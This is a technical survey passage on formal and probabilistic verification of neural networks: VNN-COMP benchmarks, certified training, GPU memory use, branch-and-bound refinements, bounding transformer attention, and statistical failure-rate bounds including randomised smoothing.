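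The number of pixels that may vary affects the same sum. If only one pixel of a VGGNet16 photograph can change, a 3 × 3 filter is affected at no more than nine of its 50,176 positions, and every other neuron in the first layer has a fixed value. The change spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with a far smaller problem than if all 150,528 values could change. VGGNet16's 18 instances range from one variable pixel to all of them, so a total score is hard to interpret without the number of pixels that may vary in each instance.

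The ReLUSplitter benchmark in the competition isolates the effect of unstable neurons. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built it by taking existing networks and rewriting them so that stable neurons became unstable while the network's function stayed the same. One way to do this uses a neuron whose input z lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU(z) = z. The same value can be written as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

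Both new ReLUs are unstable, so a verifier that could carry z forward exactly now has to relax or split them. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. The rewritten instances have a time limit three times as long.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of malicious logic hidden in a network's structure, states that formal verification "faces scalability and complexity barriers". No fixed parameter count, such as ten million, can mark the barrier for every property. If a property covers only one image, running the network once settles it, apart from rounding, whatever the network's size. The network in the VGGNet16 benchmark has almost 140 million parameters, and the tools entered in that benchmark in 2025 included nnenum, which doesn't use a GPU. Entering a benchmark is no evidence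 that a tool proved anything, though, and a proof covering changes to one pixel would tell us little about changes to the whole photograph.

The larger CIFAR-100 network is a better test because all its input values may vary, but sources disagree about its size. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured about 95 megabytes of weights. At four bytes per weight, this is about 24 million parameters, six times the competition's figure. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a range of 14.4 to 31.6 million for their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. If these larger figures are right, verifiers have already handled networks with more than ten million parameters and every pixel free to change. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a proof of one property of the CIFAR-100 network using only α-CROWN, without splitting.

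### Certified training

The developer of a network can also make it easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the scores on the training images themselves. Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each image and trains on the altered image it finds. Certified training computes bounds instead. For each training image it takes the guaranteed lower limit on

y_correct − y_j

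over all of X, for every other class j, and adjusts the weights to raise these limits. An attack can underestimate the danger because it may miss the worst image, while a bound can only overestimate it. The bounds have to be quick to compute, since training repeats the calculation millions of times, and interval bounds are the usual choice. The CIFAR-100 networks used CROWN bounds in training, according to their designers, which helps to explain why such deep networks are verifiable at all.

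The method costs accuracy because loose bounds penalise networks that are in fact robust. Suppose the lead of the correct class is

3 + y1 + y2, with y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2,

and both inputs range from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 1, so the answer never changes. Interval bounds give a minimum of −1, and training treats the image as a failure. Halving the weights on y1 and y2 raises the interval minimum to 1 and removes the penalty, but the network now responds only half as strongly to x1, which it may need to tell the classes apart.

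Developers can limit this loss of accuracy by combining bound-based training with PGD training. One of the competition's two vision transformers was trained with PGD and a bound-based term weighted at only 0.01, and it was the more accurate of the two on unaltered images. But its designers also trained it for half the ε and gave it an extra layer and smaller patches, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that the bound-based term had no effect on accuracy.

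Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on unfiltered images, so these results are true verified accuracies. On an adversarially trained digit classifier with a tolerance of 0.3, the best version of their verifier proved 76.0 per cent of images robust, out of a possible maximum of 76.5 per cent. On six CIFAR-10 classifiers with a tolerance of 2/255, the share proved robust ranged from 48.0 to 60.5 per cent. The table lists four of these seven networks.

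| Network | Tolerance | Proved | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 0.3 | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 2/255 | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 60.5% | 63.5% |

For most of these networks, the verifier is no longer the main limit. On the first CIFAR-10 network, a perfect verifier would add only 1.5 percentage points. About half of the images are either misclassified or have a counterexample, and only better training could help with those. On CNN-B-Adv, the verifier still leaves 13.5% of the images undecided. CNN-B-Adv-4, a variant of the same design, has nine points more proved accuracy despite a slightly lower upper bound, which shows how much the weights can matter even with the same architecture.

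Some of the competition's benchmarks focus on how networks are trained. The CORA team used three methods to train the same architecture, seven layers of 250 neurons, on each of three data sets, and set short time limits to see which methods make proofs fast. In 2026 the organisers added a benchmark called "challenging certified training", which has six networks and 60 instances, with an average of six minutes for each instance.

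### Where the memory goes

Verifying a large network can exhaust the available memory before it reaches the time limit. Developers of language models handle memory limits by spreading the weights over many GPUs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried this for verification with two GPUs.

The first method divides each layer's calculation between the GPUs. On a very wide network, it cut peak memory use of about 27 gigabytes almost exactly in half, but it relies on the interval limits that make the bounds much looser in deeper networks. The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage, so each GPU keeps half of every layer's weights. The GPUs exchange their halves just before calculating a layer and delete the copies afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

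The saving is limited because the weights are only one of the things in memory. CROWN also holds matrices of coefficients that link the output to each layer. For a network with d layers of width h, with C such matrices in memory at once, the peak on a single GPU is roughly

(d + C) × h²

numbers. With the weights spread over P GPUs, each one needs about

(d/P + 1 + C) × h²,

where the 1 stands for the complete layer in use at that moment. With d = 4, C = 2 and P = 2, the total falls from 6·h² to 5·h², a saving of 17 per cent. Even an unlimited number of GPUs would only bring it down to 3·h².

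The measured savings were larger than the formula predicts. On networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer, peak memory use fell by 34 to 39 per cent. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to buffers that the formula leaves out. These tests used plain CROWN, with no slopes to optimise and no branching.

Once branch and bound starts, the slopes α become the largest use of memory. The verifier stores a separate set for every subproblem it examines in parallel and for every output condition. On a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

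| Network and method | Parts at once | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, branch and bound | 512 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| Digits, branch and bound | 4,096 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| CIFAR-100, larger ResNet, α-CROWN only | – | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |

Sharing the weights made the peak slightly higher in all three cases, because the exchange uses memory too. Judging by the first two rows, each additional part uses about 0.37 megabytes, so four parts use as much memory as the entire network. The larger CIFAR-100 network needed more than four gigabytes for slopes before any splitting.

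Shared weights showed no advantage when Vorobyov and Ilyushin made both versions process the same number of parts. The experiment had initially seemed to show a 27-fold advantage, but the single-GPU runs had automatically enlarged their batches and so did different work.

A verifier with too little memory can examine fewer parts at once, but the search then takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. Randomised smoothing needs no slope variables because it only runs the network on noisy copies of an input, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

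### Tighter bounds during the search

Most verifiers compute bounds on the hidden neurons once, at the start, and keep them for the whole search. β-CROWN could in principle tighten these bounds after every split, but that would take too long because hidden neurons far outnumber outputs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where recalculating all the bounds can take 10 seconds for each subproblem.

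Their method, Clip-and-Verify, uses the splits to cut away inputs that no longer matter. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose that the search has fixed a neuron with input x1 + x2 + 1 as inactive. Only inputs with

x1 + x2 ≤ −1

remain, and these form a triangle in one corner of the square. Now consider a second neuron with input

z = x1 + 2·x2 + 0.5.

Over the whole square z ranges from −2.5 to 3.5, so the neuron is unstable.

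The faster version, relaxed clipping, replaces the triangle with the smallest box around it, in which both inputs run from −1 to 0. The upper limit of z drops to 0.5. The same smaller box can be used for all the hidden neurons, and updating their limits takes 0.3 seconds in the example where a full calculation takes 10.

Complete clipping finds the limit over the triangle itself. It uses a multiplier β, as β-CROWN does, and looks for the value of β ≥ 0 that minimises the maximum over the square of

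z − β(x1 + x2 + 1).

That maximum is |1 − β| + |2 − β| + 0.5 − β. It consists of straight pieces that meet at β = 1 and β = 2, so the verifier only has to check those two points. The upper bound on z is 0.5 at β = 1 and −0.5 at β = 2. The second bound means z can never be positive, so the neuron is stable and needs no split. With several constraints, the algorithm improves one multiplier at a time. This took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten steps, needed 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar quality.

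On a benchmark on the stability of a neural controller, complete clipping cut the number of parts in the search by 96 per cent, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell by only 27 per cent, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each part took longer to process, and the number of proofs stayed at 40. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of parts but nearly doubled the time. It did best on the hardest problems. In one task about keeping a small drone stable, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while α,β-CROWN without clipping and the version with relaxed clipping both reached the three-day limit.

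The gains on images were smaller. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. The higher totals of 131 and 144 came from using clipping together with BICCOS. BICCOS learns extra constraints from parts of the search that have already succeeded and uses them to rule out combinations of neuron states in other parts.

### Looking further ahead before a split

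Davis and colleagues extend the trial splits of filtered smart branching from one level to two. The verifier splits each candidate neuron, splits again in both halves, and scores the result. This takes a lot of computation, so the verifier does it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below, and then returns to its usual rule.

The score rewards balance. In one version, if a split fixes the state of a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

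a·b / (a + b + 1).

A split that fixes five neurons in each half scores about 2.3. A split that fixes nine in one half and one in the other also fixes ten in total, but it scores about 0.8 and leaves the half with one fixed neuron almost as hard as the original problem.

A trial split can also settle whether other neurons are active, without splitting on them. If a neuron's lower limit is at least zero in both halves of the split, it is active everywhere. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, but not in α,β-CROWN, where the slopes change with the limits and tighter limits on one neuron can loosen the bounds on another.

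Lookahead produced its largest gain in Marabou, on properties that cover broad regions of the input space, where it raised the number of instances solved with the BaBSR rule from 30 to 47 out of 235. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the number fell from 370 to 369. In α,β-CROWN, which already used filtered smart branching, adding lookahead left the number of solved CIFAR-100 instances at 112 out of 200 and raised the number on TinyImageNet from 129 to 130. Across six image benchmarks, it solved two more instances in total, and proofs that needed a search took on average 15 to 24 per cent less time.

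These totals are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues. Davis and colleagues counted counterexamples as well as proofs and allowed 360 seconds per instance, yet their baseline solved fewer CIFAR-100 instances than the 119 that β-CROWN proved in Zhou and colleagues' test. Differences in hardware and settings can evidently affect the totals more than the improvements that either team was measuring.

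The small change in solved instances is consistent with how branching scales. If each further level doubles the number of parts, a verifier that needs 20 per cent less time can complete about a third of an extra level within the same time limit, which helps only with instances that were already close to a proof.

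## Verifying transformers, 2020 to 2026

The search methods used on image classifiers rely on the ReLU being linear on either side of zero. A transformer's attention layers are not piecewise linear, because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, take exponentials and divide. Each of these operations loosens the bounds.

A transformer works on a list of vectors called tokens. In a vision transformer, each token represents one patch of the image. An attention layer multiplies each token by three tables of weights to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then combines them in three steps:

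s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_in))
y_i = a_i1·v_1 + ... + a_in·v_n

The score s_ij measures how relevant token j is to token i, and d is the number of entries in a query. The second step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third step uses these weights to average the values. A layer usually has several heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different tables. The layer adds their results to the original tokens and usually rescales each token, a step called layer normalisation. A small conventional network then processes each token separately.

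Computing q, k and v is linear, so bound propagation handles it without error. The attention scores are the first step that introduces error. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) named two main difficulties: some steps are nonlinear in several variables, and the result for each token depends on all the other tokens.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

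A score is a sum of products, each with one entry of a query and one entry of a key. Suppose that the query entry q lies between q_L and q_U and the key entry k between k_L and k_U. Then q − q_L and k − k_L are both at least zero, and so is their product. Expanding it gives a lower bound on qk that is linear in q and k. The other three combinations of limits work in the same way, and together they give the McCormick inequalities:

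qk ≥ k_L·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_L
qk ≥ k_U·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_U
qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U
qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L

Each inequality describes a plane that lies entirely below or above the curved surface qk. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the two lower planes are −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1. At q = k = 1, where the product is 1, the first gives −3 and the second gives 1. At q = k = −1, these two values are swapped. At q = k = 0, both planes give −1, although the product is 0.

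Bound propagation needs a single plane on each side, because keeping two for every product would double the number of combinations again and again. Shi and colleagues always used the first of each pair. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose between them. The higher of the two lower planes is a function with one fold, and a ReLU can express it. In the example it equals

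−q − k − 1 + ReLU(2q + 2k).

The verifier can then relax this ReLU like any other. A lower line of slope 0 gives the first plane, a slope of 1 gives the second, and a slope in between gives a mixture of the two. Their tool, BuFFeT, has two versions. One picks a plane by a fixed rule, and the other searches for the best slopes, as α-CROWN does. They tested it on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small language model, with 140 problems for each. On most problems the bounds were clearly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues, but they took longer to compute.

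Even the better plane is loose in the middle of the range. There it misses the true product by r_q × r_k, where r_q and r_k are half the widths of the two ranges. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a query has 64 entries, so a score adds 64 products and divides by 8. If every entry can move by r in either direction, the slack in one score can reach

64·r² / 8 = 8·r²,

which is 0.08 for r = 0.1 and 2 for r = 0.5. A shift of 2 in one score multiplies that token's weight, relative to the others, by about 7.4. Doubling the tolerance on the input roughly quadruples this slack.

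### The softmax

Suppose a token attends to two others, and the scores s1 and s2 can each take any value from −1 to 1. The first weight is

a1 = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2)).

A verifier that treats each operation separately bounds the numerator between 0.37 and 2.72 and the denominator between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator, and the largest by the smallest, puts the weight between 0.07 and 3.69, although a weight can never exceed 1. The upper bound is so loose because it combines exp(s1) = 2.72 in the numerator with exp(s1) = 0.37 in the denominator.

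Dividing both parts by exp(s1) removes the problem:

a1 = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1)).

The weight now depends only on the difference between the two scores. This difference lies between −2 and 2, so the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. These limits are exact if the two scores can vary independently. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives the rule for any number of tokens: a weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and every other score is at its upper limit, and largest in the reverse case.

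A method like CROWN needs bounds that are linear in the scores, so limits on the weight alone are not enough. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derived tighter curved bounds for the softmax and then replaced them with linear ones. On three digit classifiers with attention and one text classifier, the new linear bounds proved more cases than the older ones. The paper left tighter bounds for the query–key product to future work. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, now uses the paper's softmax bounds.

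### The weighted sum

Exact limits on each weight can still give a loose bound on the average. If the two tokens have fixed values of 10 and 11, and each weight is between 0.12 and 0.88, the weighted average must lie between 10.12 and 10.88. A verifier that doesn't enforce that the weights add up to 1 would allow both to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, and would get a range from about 2.5 to 18.5.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) avoids this by treating the softmax and the average as one problem. It proves that the lowest average always occurs when each score is at its upper or lower limit. It also shows which combinations to try. The verifier sorts the tokens by value, then sets the scores of the first k tokens to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. With n tokens, k ranges from 0 to n, so 128 tokens need 129 candidates instead of 2^128.

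No method that knows only the range of each score and a fixed number for each value can do better. To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to use the connections between scores, or between scores and values. Take a token whose score is x and whose value is −x, with x between −1 and 1, next to a second token whose score and value are both 0. The output is

−x / (1 + exp(−x)).

The token's weighted value has a maximum of 0.27, at x = −1. A verifier that bounds the score and the value separately multiplies the largest value, 1, by the largest weight, 0.73, and gets an upper bound of 0.73. No input produces both, because increasing the token's value decreases its attention weight.

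### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts a token's average from each of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a fixed scale and offset. The division causes the same problem as in the softmax. If a token has two entries, x and −x, with x between 1 and 2, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is x, so the normalised token is always (1, −1). But bounding x and the standard deviation separately gives a range from 0.5 to 2 for the first normalised entry.

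A real token has many more entries, which makes the problem worse. Ataei considers a token of length 768, as in GPT-2 small, that can move by a total distance ρ in any direction. If one entry moves the whole distance, the others cannot move, so the squared movement adds at most ρ²/768 to the variance, which is the average of the squared deviations. A verifier that bounds each entry separately allows every entry to move almost the whole distance at once, so its estimate of this term is 767 times too large.

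An alternative is batch normalisation, which uses averages and variances saved from training. These are constants, so the step is linear and adds no difficulty for a verifier. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation.

### Splitting a curve instead of a ReLU

Branch and bound needs a way to divide the problem, and attention has no obvious place to split. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error completely, but a curve keeps some error after every split. For exp(z) with z between −1 and 1, the straight line through the endpoints is off by up to 0.56. After a split at zero, the maximum error is still 0.08 on the left half and 0.21 on the right. Splitting slightly to the right of zero would be better because it would even out the two errors.

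GenBaB extends branch and bound to such functions. Shi, Jin and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It divides the range of an input to any nonlinear step, including a product, and computes new linear bounds for each part. It finds good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table for the search to look up. Kaulen and colleagues list GenBaB among the methods in α,β-CROWN.

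Smaller ranges also let the planes bound a product more tightly. If q and k both range from −1 to 1, the planes are off by 1 at the centre. Halving the range of q reduces this error to 0.5. Halving both ranges reduces it to 0.25 but leaves four parts to check. Every score contains 64 products, so a verifier can split only a few of them.

### Which step makes attention hard

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax attention for the difficulty of verifying transformers. Ataei's analysis points to the product of query and key instead. If the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary, the exact worst case is quick to compute. The output is a weighted average, and it exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

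exp(s_1)·(v_1 − λ) + ... + exp(s_n)·(v_n − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. The verifier can therefore maximize each term separately, add the results and check the sign. Repeating this for different values of λ narrows down the maximum. On GPT-2 small, the calculation took a median of 0.13 seconds per case, including the softmax.

If the query varies as well, every score changes with it and the terms no longer separate. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard, even with only two tokens whose entries each vary within a range. The proof encodes the known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. When the scores can move by between 1.12 and 2, no fast method can even approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's range in every case, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

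These are worst-case results, like the one for ReLU networks, and a trained model may be easier to verify. The easy case rarely applies to images, because every pixel can change in a robustness problem, and so can every patch and query.

### From linear bounds to zonotopes and exact methods

The 2020 algorithm extended CROWN's linear bounds to attention. It remained the standard baseline for years, and Liu, Zhang and Zhao still used it in 2026.

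In 2021 Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues took another route with DeepT, which they described in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. DeepT uses zonotopes, which write each uncertain quantity as a fixed number plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. For the earlier sums y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, intervals put the product between −4 and 4. But writing out the product in terms of the shared variables gives

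y1·y2 = x1² − x2²,

because the mixed terms cancel. Each square lies between 0 and 1, so the product lies between −1 and 1, which is exact. The squares themselves do not fit into a zonotope, so the method has to cover them with new variables, and information is lost there.

Exact verification has so far required replacing softmax attention. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. An exact solver can handle sparsemax as it handles ReLUs, although it still has to deal with the products of queries and keys. They found that these transformers tended to be less robust than fully connected networks of similar size, though generally more accurate. They call their method an interim solution, and it doesn't cover the softmax attention that most transformers use.

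### The competition's vision transformers

The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision transformer benchmark, based on its work on GenBaB. The table compares its two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Training | PGD only | PGD and interval bounds |
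| Tolerance in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Tolerance in the test | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

Smaller patches produce many more scores. Each head computes one score for every pair of patches, which makes 16 scores with four patches and 256 with 16. Over all heads and layers, the first network computes 96 scores and the second 2,304, counting only the patches, although the two networks have almost the same number of parameters.

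Each network has 100 images. Besides the images that PGD could break, the designers removed those that a plain CROWN-like method could already prove. Three of the seven tools have results on this benchmark in 2025:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share of 200 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| PyRAT | 83 | 0 | 41.5% |
| NeuralSAT | 67 | 0 | 33.5% |

α,β-CROWN left 75 images without an answer, and no tool found a counterexample for any image. Because the designers had already removed most images with counterexamples, the benchmark is a poor test of soundness. A tool with a bug that made it report false proofs would probably lose no points. Kaulen and colleagues refer readers to SoundnessBench for that purpose.

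For comparison, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances in the same competition. The CIFAR-100 networks have 33 to 56 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, with the same number of variable inputs and the same time limit. The two figures suggest that transformers are far harder to verify per parameter than convolutional networks, but the comparison is imprecise because the designers filtered each benchmark separately and the CIFAR-100 total includes 29 counterexamples.

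The number of inputs also matters for transformers. Kaulen and colleagues list a vision transformer among the components of LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network has 203,000 parameters, almost three times as many as the networks in the vision transformer benchmark, but only four inputs. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 instances. Another benchmark, cGAN, includes transformers that generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. The benchmark has only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 instances. The property covers only pictures that the generator can produce from those inputs, not every small change to a photograph.

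### Tighter bounds in 2026

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added their exact treatment of the softmax to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with a single attention block. The models for clothing images and greyscale photographs also have a conventional network after the attention block. For these models, the verifier used the better of its own bound and CROWN's for each competing class.

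| Task | Tolerance | Proved by CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling the digits 0 and 1 apart, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Items of clothing | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows count only images the network classifies correctly, while the last two rows count all test images. The gain is largest when there are only two classes. With all ten digits, even the new method leaves most images unverified. The CIFAR-10 classifier is only 34.6 per cent accurate on unaltered images.

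On some small attention blocks, the exact softmax also did better than branch and bound. In one test, it proved 62.5 per cent of cases, while branch and bound, given ten minutes per case, proved 50 per cent. Across the selected tests, it took less than a tenth of a second per case, while branch and bound took between 268 and 395 seconds on average. But α-CROWN did better at a tolerance of 0.03 on a block that adds the attention result to the original tokens. The exact method removes only the error from the softmax, so its advantage depends on how much of the total error the softmax causes.

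Ataei tested a different method on a trained language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The method treats each product of uncertain quantities as a new variable and uses semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, to keep these variables consistent with one another. Unlike Vertex-Softmax, it can therefore account for one change in a token affecting both its score and its value. When the allowed change is small, halving it reduces the method's error to about a quarter.

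The test covered all 144 heads on five short texts. Each token's vector could move in any direction by a small fraction of its length. This movement was applied after layer normalisation, so the methods did not have to bound that step. The table shows how far each method's upper bound exceeded the highest output found, as a multiple of the output's observed range.

| Change to each token | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Semidefinite method |
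|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

These are medians over 720 cases, each with five tokens. At a change of 1 per cent, CROWN's error is more than twice the range of the output. Ataei's method is tighter in every case, but much slower. It took a median of 22 seconds per case with five tokens, while CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds. With 13 tokens, its median rose to 382 seconds. Each case covers one head and one direction of its output, so a bound proves nothing about which word the model will choose next.

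Splitting the range of the scores helped here too. On one of the texts, with a change of 1 per cent, using 24 semidefinite programs per head cut the median error from 0.087 to 0.020. Giving α-CROWN more time made little difference. On the cases from one text, increasing the rounds of slope optimisation from 20 to 500 changed the median comparison with the semidefinite method by less than 0.1 per cent.

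Ataei explains why better slopes help so little. Methods like CROWN bound each operation separately and add up the worst cases, even if no single input produces them all. In layer normalisation, the simplest example, they count one shared distance 767 times. The same problem occurs across a whole layer of GPT-2. Ataei subtracted the linear part of several layers, which bound propagation handles exactly, and examined the remaining curved part. Adding separate worst cases overestimated the curved part by a median factor of 140. At the smaller changes tested, CROWN's own bounds were looser than this sum by a further factor of 1.26 to 2.34.

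### Proofs based on how a model works

All of these methods treat the weights as arbitrary numbers. Verification might take less work if we already knew how the network computes its answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Mechanistic interpretability means using a network's weights to reconstruct the procedure it has learned. Their proofs give a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible lists, a different property from robustness around one input.

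Take a transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 possible lists, about 16.8 million, and running the model on every one of them is a valid proof of its accuracy. Now suppose that the model has a single head, which gives larger numbers higher scores and copies the number with the most weight to the output. If the scores depend only on the last number in the list and the number being scored, there are 64 possible last numbers and 2,016 pairs of numbers to compare. That makes 129,024 comparisons, less than a hundredth of the number of lists. If the largest number's score leads each of the other three by at least 5, its weight is at least

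1 / (1 + 3·exp(−5)) = 0.98.

The proof then has to show that the other tokens, with a combined weight of at most 0.02, cannot change the answer.

But a trained model only approximately follows such a procedure. Its weights also contain small irregular parts that the explanation doesn't cover, and a short proof has to assume their worst-case effect. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that a more faithful explanation gave a tighter bound on accuracy. They identified the accumulation of errors from these unexplained parts as a main obstacle.

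A larger model may not have such a clear pattern. In GPT-2 small, Ataei looked for heads in which one token was certain to score higher than all the others under every allowed change. Only two of 6,480 cases met this condition. It is stricter than the example needs, because the tokens there do not vary continuously. But at a change of 1 per cent, the upper and lower limits on a single weight typically differed by a factor of about 14, so a proof for most of these heads would have to account for attention to several tokens.

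## Guarantees that hold with high probability, 2019 to 2026

A proof has to account for every operation inside a network, and in GPT-2 small the bounds are already loose for a single attention head. Sampling avoids this problem because the tester only has to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and count the failures. Each run, or forward pass, takes more computation in a larger model, but the number of runs needed for a given guarantee is the same for a classifier with 4,226 parameters as for a language model with a trillion. The result is a probabilistic guarantee, which bounds how often the network fails but does not rule out failure.

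In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons to use sampling on language models. Verifiers need the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. There is also almost always some prompt that produces a bad answer, so a guarantee covering every prompt would be false, and it is more useful to estimate how often the model fails.

### Counting failures

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution, meaning a rule for drawing inputs at random. The chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.3 per cent and n = 1,000, this is just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failure in 1,000 samples can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. The general limit is

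p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. To get below one failure in a million, the tester needs about three million samples without a failure.

The Clopper–Pearson method, published in 1934, extends this to tests with failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing as few failures as were observed. One failure in 1,000 samples gives a limit of 0.47 per cent, and five give about 1.05 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence level means that if many testers repeated the whole experiment, at least 95 per cent would get a limit at or above the true failure rate.

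The formula assumes independent samples. If a tester writes 1,000 prompts by filling in ten templates, and each template always succeeds or always fails, there are only ten independent samples, and the limit is 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a safety filter misses, so n in its formula is the number of malicious examples only. If a test has 900 harmless prompts and 100 attacks, and the filter catches every attack, the limit on missed attacks is 3 per cent.

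Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson method to a single prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both harmless and harmful answers. The researchers used the two-sided version of the method, which gives both a lower and an upper limit on the failure rate. This version divides the allowed chance of error between the two limits, so 1,000 samples with no harmful answers give an upper limit of 0.37 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In their example, the model produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature controls how readily it picks less likely words. When no sample is harmful, the lower limit is zero, whether harmful answers are rare or impossible, so Nazeri and colleagues developed a separate method that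 adds up the exact probabilities of harmful answers.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses counts over random inputs to get a guarantee for every input within a certain distance of an image. The method builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most frequent answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ.

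Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the second most frequent. The answer of g cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two terms are 2.326 and −2.326, and

R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

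The formula follows from a worst case. Moving the image also moves the centre of the noise. For a given p_A, the f that loses its majority soonest is one whose output changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. If f classifies 99 per cent of the noisy copies as "ship", that boundary lies 2.326 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Moving the image 0.5 towards the boundary reduces the share to 91 per cent, moving it 1 reduces the share to 63 per cent, and moving it 1.16 reduces the share to one half. Any other f with the same p_A keeps its majority over at least the same distance, so the tester does not need to know anything about its layers.

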